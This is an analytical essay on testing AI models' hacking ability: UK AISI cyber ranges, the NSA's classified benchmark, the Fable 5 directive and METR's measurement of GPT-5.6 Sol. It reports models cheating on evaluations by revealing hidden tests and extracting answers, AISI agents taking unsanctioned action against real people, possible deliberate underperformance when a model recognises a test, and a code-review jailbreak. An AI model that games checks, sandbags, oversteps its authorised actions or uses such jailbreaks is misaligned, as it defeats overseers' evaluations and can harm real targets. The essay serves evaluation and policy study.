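Outsiders couldn't check what Claude had done for the GTG-1002 hackers, because the evidence was in Anthropic's private records. Testers can produce evidence that is easier to check by letting a model attack a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this and publishes the results. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within the UK's science and technology department, so it is a civilian assessor.

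AISI started with simpler tests called capture-the-flag challenges, which human hackers use for practice. The player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and included hardly any of the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid. Models were also getting good at them. AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

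### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known early range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small company network. It has 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

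Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better. If the two versions were equally able, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The later version's results on a second range, "Cooling Tower", are some evidence of improvement, though. AISI reported in May that it finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

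Both ranges were easy in important ways. The attacker began with access to the network, and AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate parts for office work, administration and research. Its defences include encrypted internal traffic and software that automatically blocks malicious programs. The designers had built a chain of weaknesses into the earlier ranges for the attacker to find. They planted no route into Zero Energy, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

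On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
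| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

AISI asked the models to take control of the research part of the network by obtaining the scrambled form of its main administrator's password, and gave them no hints. To do this, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

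#### How much the result shows

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show how the public versions would perform. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates.

Other simplifications may have made the attack harder. The simulated company had no real users to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old equipment that intruders often exploit. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

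The most serious flaw was a mistake. An error in the range's router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could skip the outer computers they were supposed to break into first. AISI called this starting position "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login details. The chance of a complete attack is

$$P(\text{takeover}) = P(\text{getting in}) \times P(\text{takeover once in})$$

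and the Astra runs measured only the second factor. If a model could get in one time in five, it would take over the network at most 20% of the time, however well it did afterwards. The second factor is also less certain than a perfect score suggests. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of winning twelve times in a row. AISI plans to give the next version of the range two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

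AISI also thinks it may have underestimated the models, because better supporting software, more computing power or a human steering the attack could improve the results.

### What the intelligence side contributed

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps organisations defend their networks and is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. AISI stated in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had built its harder ranges "in consultation with" the NCSC. Help Net Security reported more specifically that the NCSC helped review the security architecture, the overall design of the defences.

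AISI built Zero Energy with the help of SpecterOps, an American security company. SpecterOps' product page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building the ranges in earlier research. SpecterOps sells dozens of ready-made scenarios and builds others to order, so another civilian assessor could buy much the same expertise.

The NCSC reviewers' recommendations are not public, and neither is whether they used classified information. AISI calls the network "threat-modelled", which means somebody worked out who might attack it and how. They could have done this from GCHQ's intelligence or from published reports of past attacks. AISI doesn't mention any classified input in its public summaries, but it might well leave it out if there was any.

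Even if the reviewers did draw on secrets, the main result hardly depends on them, because the Astra models got past any defences the reviewers added. The review matters more for interpreting GPT-5.6 Sol's failure, since Sol might have solved the network as it was before the NCSC reviewed it.

The NCSC also helped interpret the result. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He based this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. AISI can't learn how well British companies defend themselves from one simulated network, but the NCSC sees many real ones. Security firms could also provide such evidence from their customers' networks, though the NCSC probably has an unusually broad view. Haigh didn't estimate the share or publish the data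 behind his conclusion, so outsiders have little to check.

### Why so much of the expertise is public

Security researchers publish software flaws so that others can fix them. Many flaws receive a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). CyberScoop reported that Palo Alto Networks scanned its products with AI models and released advisories covering 26 CVE entries, compared with fewer than five in a typical month. Nuclear weapons laboratories do not routinely publish design details to help others prepare for them.

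Companies also publish reports on attackers' methods. Darktrace's *Inside ZionSiphon* (2026) analyses malicious software aimed at Israeli water systems, including its functions for interfering with chlorine and pressure controls. Range designers can learn from such reports how attackers work without asking an intelligence agency.

Private firms also employ many of the people who can judge hacking skill. The training company Hack The Box sells an AI range where customers can compare people and models against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), AI teams in a contest that April solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as 403 human teams. Human teams did far better on the final, multi-step challenges. These scores are long out of date, but the contest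 shows that a private company can also find hundreds of human teams to compare models with.

One objection is that public knowledge comes mostly from attacks that somebody noticed. The most skilled attackers are the least likely to get caught, so an assessor who relies on published reports could overlook the best attacks.

The NCSC's observations suggest that this matters less for most of the AI-assisted attacks it sees. It reported a marked rise in them after September 2026, but found that the attackers exploited weaknesses that weren't new. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* adds that, according to the NCSC, the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers no new abilities. This suggests that public expertise remains relevant, though the NCSC can only describe attacks that it has detected and is willing to discuss.

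### A working attack proves itself

To pass Zero Energy, a model had to submit the correct scrambled password, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* explains. AISI had created the account, so it could check the answer by comparing two strings of characters, without needing to know how the model had got in. When it began the tests, AISI knew of no route into the network.

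A hacker can find out whether an attack works by trying it. Nuclear testers can't do this, so the Nth Country physicists had to wait for weapons designers to tell them whether their bomb would work. The simulated computers on a range can also run the same software as real ones, so an attack on them resembles a real attack much more closely than growing a harmless virus resembles making a weapon.

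This advantage applies only when the model carries out the attack. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, found that a model asked to look for flaws in software will report hundreds, most of them wrong. Dragos' *Refuted by Default* describes reported "attacks" that assume the attacker is already an administrator. Someone marking written claims like these needs either an expert or a way to test them.

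A correct answer can also be misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds the answer through a fault in the test hasn't shown that it can break into a network. The router error in Zero Energy raises a similar problem, because evaluators couldn't tell from the correct password that the model had skipped the outer defences. Someone has to read the record of what the model did, which takes security expertise and patience but no clearance. AISI has released a free tool called Transect to help evaluators do this.

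Failures are harder to interpret than successes. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more computing time or better tools, so its score shows only that it failed under AISI's conditions.

#### From a solved range to uplift

AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but its results allow a rough estimate for novices. If a novice couldn't break into such a network alone, and only had to start the model and wait, the uplift would be close to the model's own success rate. It could be much smaller for professional hackers, who might succeed without the model.

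The novice would first need a model without safeguards. Haigh expects open-weight models, which users can run without safeguards, to reach abilities like Astra's during 2027, because AISI has found that they trail the leading models by four to six months. A novice would also have to avoid being caught, which is one of the things Zero Energy didn't test.

Letting models carry out attacks is also dangerous. During a routine evaluation earlier in 2026, AISI's agents took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and it announced security changes to its evaluations in October. Someone could argue from this that only security agencies should run such tests, but the reason would be their ability to contain a model safely, not their knowledge of how to judge it.

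### What a range leaves out

#### Skilled defenders

Many organisations have a security operations team that watches for intruders and shuts them out. Haigh warned that the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable one. Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the team has a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step. A model that never fails otherwise would get through with probability

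$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

If the defenders have only a 1% chance of catching the model at each step, the model gets through 72% of the time. The result depends heavily on how good the defenders are and how quietly the model works, and a test without defenders doesn't measure either of these.

The security firm Irregular did test evasion. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 52% on evasion challenges, compared with 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores for finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Astra may therefore be much better than Sol at breaking in but hardly better at staying hidden.

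Irregular also found that Astra couldn't successfully attack "fully hardened targets", although it had a perfect record on AISI's hardened network. The two results could both be right, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and AISI's router error let the model skip some of the defences. Both testers published their findings, so other people can see the apparent conflict and ask for a test that would settle it.

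A civilian institute could hire a commercial security team to defend its range. The main obstacle is cost, since twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take some 180 hours, with several people on duty throughout. Secret knowledge becomes important for testing whether a model can match the secret tradecraft of state hackers, and the NSA has its own benchmark for that.

#### Unusual industrial systems

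Power stations and water plants use computers to control physical equipment, often with specialised software that few hackers know. The Cooling Tower range includes such systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version completed the whole range.

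One simulated plant can't represent all the others, and realistic copies are expensive. The US Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory runs a detailed model of a water treatment plant for the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. In the summer of 2025, the laboratory's researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to re-create attacks on the model plant to study the defences. They estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* acknowledged that the laboratory had expertise and equipment that an AI company wouldn't have.

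This supports the view that companies need government partners for some tests, but it is weaker evidence that they need classified knowledge. Anthropic published an account of the work, and according to AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, the laboratory hopes to release its attack-replication tool as open-source software. At many plants, the people who know the controls best work for the owner or the manufacturer. They may keep the details confidential, but a security agency wouldn't automatically have them.

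#### Secret defences

The case for involving security agencies is much stronger when the target is a military or intelligence network. A civilian can't build an accurate copy without knowing how the network works, and a successful test would reveal the real network's weaknesses. Both the range and the results would probably have to be secret.

The agency could still borrow most of the method. AISI has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The agency could run it on a copy of its own network and report only whether the model got in. British civilian and intelligence bodies already cooperate on live government systems. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a joint centre of the NCSC and the science department that is exploring how to use frontier models to defend those systems.

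A public range can also help officials decide when they need a secret test. A model that can't take over an ordinary company network probably can't take over a better-defended military one, so officials have less reason to test it in secret. If the model succeeds, the public result doesn't show whether military defences would stop it. This assumes that the military network is better defended, which only people with access to it can check.

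## Testing hacking ability in secret: the NSA benchmark

AISI publishes what it learns from its cyber ranges, including its own mistakes. In June 2026 the US government decided to test AI models' hacking ability in secret, with the NSA in the lead. Outsiders have more expertise in hacking than in any other field that misuse assessors look at, so if the argument for having security agencies do the testing holds for hacking, it probably holds for weapons too.

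### What the order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its third section, as printed in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a testing scheme:

- The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well AI models can hack.
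- They also set a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, judging each model, or both.
- Officials share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".
- Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get it early. The government helps to choose these partners.
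- Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

NIST has only a consulting role.

A developer can refuse to hand over its model but has no say in whether the NSA labels it, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a company whose model has it might worry about what else the government could do.

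An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model, and Trump rejected it because he feared losing the American lead over China. Thirty days is long enough to run a test like AISI's, but it may be too short to build a harder one if a model passes all the existing tests.

The scheme covers only hacking. Unlike the 2024 memorandum, the order has no plan for testing whether AI can help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, so it requires secret tests only in the field where the public knows most. This is probably because hacking was already a danger. Two months earlier, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding software flaws.

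### Reasons for keeping the test secret

The order doesn't explain why the benchmark has to be classified, but there is a good case for it. The NSA knows about unpublished software flaws, foreign hackers' tools, and how the most sensitive networks are defended. Developers can also train their models on a public test.

#### Unpublished flaws

Flaws that only the NSA knows about make excellent test material because a model can't have read about them in its training data. Secret flaws are also available outside the NSA. Software makers have reports of flaws they haven't fixed yet, security firms regularly find new ones, and testers can write their own into a program. A civilian tester would have to keep this material private, which requires locked files and confidentiality agreements but no security clearance.

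Only the NSA, however, can find out how much of its own list a model would rediscover. Suppose the agency secretly knows of 20 flaws in a widely used program. A model finds 50 real flaws, and 10 of them are on the agency's list. Anyone with the model could then find about half of the agency's secrets. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws the program has in total, by the method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake:

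$$\frac{20 \times 50}{10} = 100$$

The agency and the model have found 60 different flaws between them, so about 40 are left. The true number left is probably higher, because both are likely to have found the easy flaws.

A security firm could do the same calculation with its own list, and the estimate of 100 would be just as good. But the firm couldn't tell the government which of the NSA's secrets were about to become common knowledge. The government would have to keep that result classified, since publishing it would reveal part of the NSA's list. Although she criticizes the scheme, Hickok (2026) similarly argues in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

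#### Foreign hackers' tools and tradecraft

Intelligence on foreign hackers' tools helps to set the baseline, which is how often the hackers succeed without a model. Suppose a state hacking group breaks into a certain kind of network 70% of the time with its own secret tools, and would manage 75% with a model. The model's uplift is 5 percentage points. A civilian who believed that the group had only public tools, and put its baseline at 40%, would estimate the uplift at 35 points. Civilians without access to this intelligence will tend to overrate how much a model helps the strongest attackers. Their baseline should be about right for novices and ordinary criminals, who mostly use tools that anyone can get.

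The unpublished methods of professional hackers matter more for testing whether a model can avoid detection. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it knows methods that have worked undetected and can check whether a model comes up with them.

Whether the benchmark requires classified knowledge depends on the threshold. If the order covers any model that can hack as well as a competent criminal gang, public knowledge is enough to write the test. If a model has to match the NSA's hackers to be covered, only the NSA or a similar agency can write it. The threshold is secret, so outsiders can't tell which kind of test the order requires.

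#### The test on classified networks

The best evidence for secret testing is a trial on real systems. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours. US intelligence agencies had run the exercise with Anthropic through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for using the model to secure critical software. The official cautioned that the model could not necessarily exploit the weaknesses that quickly.

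Senator Mark Warner had already given a more alarming account at a hearing on 11 June. Citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, he said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The official's caveat could matter a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose the model found 30 weaknesses, and each had an independent 5% chance of letting an attacker in. The chance that at least one would work is

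$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

If each had only a 0.5% chance, the total would be about 14%. Nobody has published the number or severity of the weaknesses.

No civilian could have run this test without access to the networks, and a copy realistic enough to replace them would also have been secret. But the agencies learned more from the exercise about their networks than about Mythos. To judge the model, one would also want to know how long human testers took to find the same weaknesses, whether older models found them too, and whether Mythos had started inside the networks. The agencies could answer all three questions without describing any of the weaknesses. For now, the public has two conflicting accounts of the exercise and no way to choose between them.

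#### Training on the test

When a developer trains a model on questions that later appear in a test, the score stops measuring ability. Suppose a model can really solve half of the problems in a benchmark, but has seen the answers to 40% of them. It will score

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 70\%$$

Developers usually want high scores, but on this benchmark they might prefer a low one to avoid the label. A developer who knew those 40% of the questions could train the model to fail them. If the model still answered half of the rest correctly, its score would fall to 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If the threshold were 60%, an ordinary leak would get a harmless model labelled, and a cynical developer could keep a dangerous one under the threshold.

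This is a strong reason to keep the questions private, as Scale AI did with DualChem, but it isn't a reason to classify them. Testers can also build a new test once models solve the old one, as AISI did with its ranges.

The threshold also doesn't have to be completely secret. A writer for Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler measure, such as computing power or a list of abilities, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Export controls on computer hardware already set public limits on things like processor speed. A developer can design a model to stay just under a public limit, but officials could revise the limit as models change.

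### From a secret test to secret rules

Before the order, the main body testing models for the government was NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the former AI Safety Institute was then called. It had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations by May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. NIST (2026) announced that the centre's newest agreements with companies also supported testing in classified environments, and that evaluators from across the government could take part. A civilian body had therefore already arranged to work with secrets, which counts against the premise that civilian assessors can't hold or receive them.

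The same month, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) mentioned a *Washington Post* report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. The order largely settled this in the NSA's favour. About a week after Trump signed it, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times. CAISI went on testing models internally. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

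In a letter to the White House on 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" but asked officials to let CAISI keep working alongside the agency and publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He pointed out that the centre had published research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek so that businesses could avoid them. Most of those businesses would have been unable to use a classified version.

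The rules of the voluntary scheme were ready by the August deadline, but the White House didn't publish them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not these rules. An official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision baffling and objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

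One of the programme's rules has become public. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the White House had told developers it would exclude open-weight models. The NSA can still test these models after release, but by then the developer can't recall them, so testing before release would be especially valuable.

On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued several agencies to obtain the rules, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis of the scheme. It said in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that it wanted rigorous testing of models but didn't trust the administration to treat companies fairly. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to release the rules.

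The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes the government's list, the rules are a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which protects properly classified information, although in August the official had talked as if it were unclassified. Officials may have classified some of it later. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have a model early, and the government argued that these came from confidential customer lists.

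A customer list has no bearing on whether a civilian can judge a model's hacking ability, though there may be good reason to keep the list private. Even if the test questions have to be secret, officials would need separate reasons for withholding the threshold, the rules and the partners' names. Hickok objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and that it gives no role to GAO, the congressional audit office.

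#### One agency as author, examiner and user

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the NSA has both the access and the expertise to catch a mistake the way the visiting academics did with the 2006 bioterrorism assessment.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The cleared agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. The federation also proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

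The first change would probably catch technical errors and take only a modest amount of time. It would do less to make the assessment independent, because the centres depend on government sponsors, often the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre may hesitate to tell a major customer that its benchmark is badly designed. The public also wouldn't see the assessors' reports unless somebody required an unclassified version.

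The NSA also has its own uses for the models it judges. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August. As DiMolfetta notes, "access" could mean testing models or using them. According to a *New York Times* report that he cites, the agency was already trying out Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model found weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This experience should make the NSA a better judge of what a skilled hacker can do with a model. Using models also gives the agency an interest in getting powerful ones early, and a low threshold would bring it more of them.

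### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Hersman uses these restrictions as her main example of poor information sharing. The NSA's benchmark wasn't due until August, and the government used export controls rather than the voluntary scheme. But the case is the best public example of officials acting on security evidence they didn't publish.

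On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter was sent (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, but the government had given it only verbal evidence. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. This might worry somebody because a person who gets a list of flaws to fix can exploit them instead.

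Anthropic made several objections:

- In the demonstration it had reviewed, the technique revealed only a few minor flaws that people already knew about.
- Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak.
- The US government, AISI and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.
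- No developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

The second objection is that the jailbroken Fable provides no uplift if an attacker can get the same help from GPT-5.5. Anthropic had a commercial interest in arguing this, but outsiders could check much of the claim by giving the same code to other models.

More than 100 security experts and executives, led by former Facebook security head Alex Stamos, supported the company in an open letter on 14 June. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to SC Media, they argued that the jailbreak only allowed secure code review, which they didn't consider an offensive ability, and that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese open-source model Kimi could do similar work. SecurityWeek reported that they asked the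 government to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks.

The experts' letter is fairly strong evidence about the jailbreak, because the signatories review code like this for a living. It is weaker evidence about Mythos 5. Anthropic tightly limited access to that model, so some signatories may never have used it. They also wanted the tools back for their own defensive work. The letter is also consistent with the report that Mythos found weaknesses in classified systems within hours, since other models might have found them too. The agencies could settle the matter by running GPT-5.5 on the same networks and publishing only how the two models compared.

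The government then relaxed the controls in stages. In late June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

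Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter to block the behaviour described in a report by Amazon. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic claimed the filter stopped the technique 99.9% of the time, but expected it to block harmless programming requests more often. CAISI, the civilian centre that could no longer publish, tested the safeguards. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

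The public part of the case began with one company's report about another company's product. Anthropic could write a filter only once it knew which technique to block, and a civilian agency then checked the safeguards. Officials may have had classified evidence of a wider danger that they couldn't share with Anthropic or the letter's signatories. But if they had evidence of a danger well beyond that technique, the government would have had little reason to lift the controls 18 days after imposing them.

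## Whether security agencies have the machine learning skill: the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

An agency that writes a secret hacking benchmark needs people who know how state hackers work. To run the benchmark, it also needs people who can get a language model to do its best on the tasks and then judge whether the score reflects the model's ability. Weapons designers and intelligence analysts don't learn these skills in their ordinary work, but the fourth premise of the security agencies' case is that the agencies have them. Even specialists find this work hard. When METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three very different results from a test unrelated to weapons.

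### From 11 hours to more than 270

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can keep working.

METR gives each model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. If the horizon is $h$ hours, the chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ hours is roughly

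$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

The horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks. Suppose two models each complete 80% of one-hour tasks, but the first completes 20% of 16-hour tasks and the second completes 67%. The formula gives the first a horizon of 4 hours and the second 256 hours. Scoring a few long tasks differently can therefore change the result greatly.

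METR had to make such a decision because it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to check its work. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

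| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the usual method put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Sol would have looked like a huge advance if cheating had counted as success.

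Each way of scoring has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may make the 11.3-hour figure too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores OpenAI shared, it still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. An independent tester therefore had to rely partly on the developer's own figures.

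METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR said that this review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information.

### Cheating in misuse tests

METR was measuring general ability at software work, so a long time horizon doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. But many misuse tests also score a model automatically on a set of tasks and compare the total with a threshold, so cheating can distort their results in the same way.

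The US civilian testing centre at NIST found that some models working on Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, had searched the internet and found the answers or a walkthrough. This was rare, though it happened in at least 0.3% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 did it three times and o3 once, and the testers didn't catch any other model solving a puzzle this way. These models are now old, and NIST warned that cheating could become a bigger problem if more capable models also get better at it. It cited research using deliberately impossible tasks, in which some leading models cheated most of the time and more capable models generally cheated more.

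The way testers count cheating could decide whether a model is judged dangerous. Suppose a government calls a model dangerous if it succeeds in at least half of its attempts at a hacking benchmark. In 100 attempts, the model succeeds without cheating 40 times, fails 30 times and cheats 30 times. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers drop those attempts (40 out of 70), and 70% if cheating counts as success, so two of the three rules would make it dangerous. METR published its results under all three rules, so readers could see that the score depended on the rule. If the benchmark were classified, they would not know that the testers had chosen one.

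Cheating further complicates hacking tests because some methods, such as breaking into the scoring software, demonstrate some hacking skill, while others, such as finding a walkthrough online, demonstrate very little. As with AISI's ranges, someone has to read the records of the runs to find out how the model cheated.

### Getting a model to show its full ability

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, but poor elicitation makes it look less capable, which is more dangerous because the result is falsely reassuring.

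Suppose a weapons laboratory writes 100 secret questions and marks every answer correctly. The model can answer 70 of them, but it refuses 35 of those because its safeguards are still on, and it runs out of computing budget on another 15. It scores 20, and the laboratory reports that there is little to worry about. An attacker who found a way around the refusals and paid for longer runs would get 70 correct answers, so the laboratory's conclusion is wrong even though its answer key is right.

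#### Safeguards and tools

OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, so that safeguards wouldn't hide what the model could do. It also supplied a setup guide for Codex, software that lets the model write and run code. Any tester of a closed model, with or without a clearance, depends on the developer for a railfree version.

Faulty tools can also lower a score without anyone noticing. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes refusals and tool faults that testers found by reading the records of their runs. A tester who looked only at the scores would have recorded these as things the model couldn't do.

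#### Money and repeated attempts

A tester also has to decide how much computing to pay for. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used completed runs to work out what each model would have scored with a smaller budget. On Cybench, success rose with the budget. On a test of defensive security work, it didn't rise in the same way, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while spending less than some other models. Since extra spending hardly helps on some tasks, a tester has to find out by trying where it does.

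Luck matters too. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models on simulated networks, found that results varied a lot from one run to the next. If a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack, a tester who runs it once will probably see it fail. An attacker who runs it ten times has a much better chance of at least one success:

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

This assumes that the runs are independent, that failures don't alert the defenders, and that the attacker can tell which run worked. Repeated attempts therefore help much less with a bomb design than with hacking.

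#### Models that recognise a test

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. A model that recognises a test might refuse more often, behave better than usual or do badly on purpose. If it did badly on purpose, extra computing time wouldn't help.

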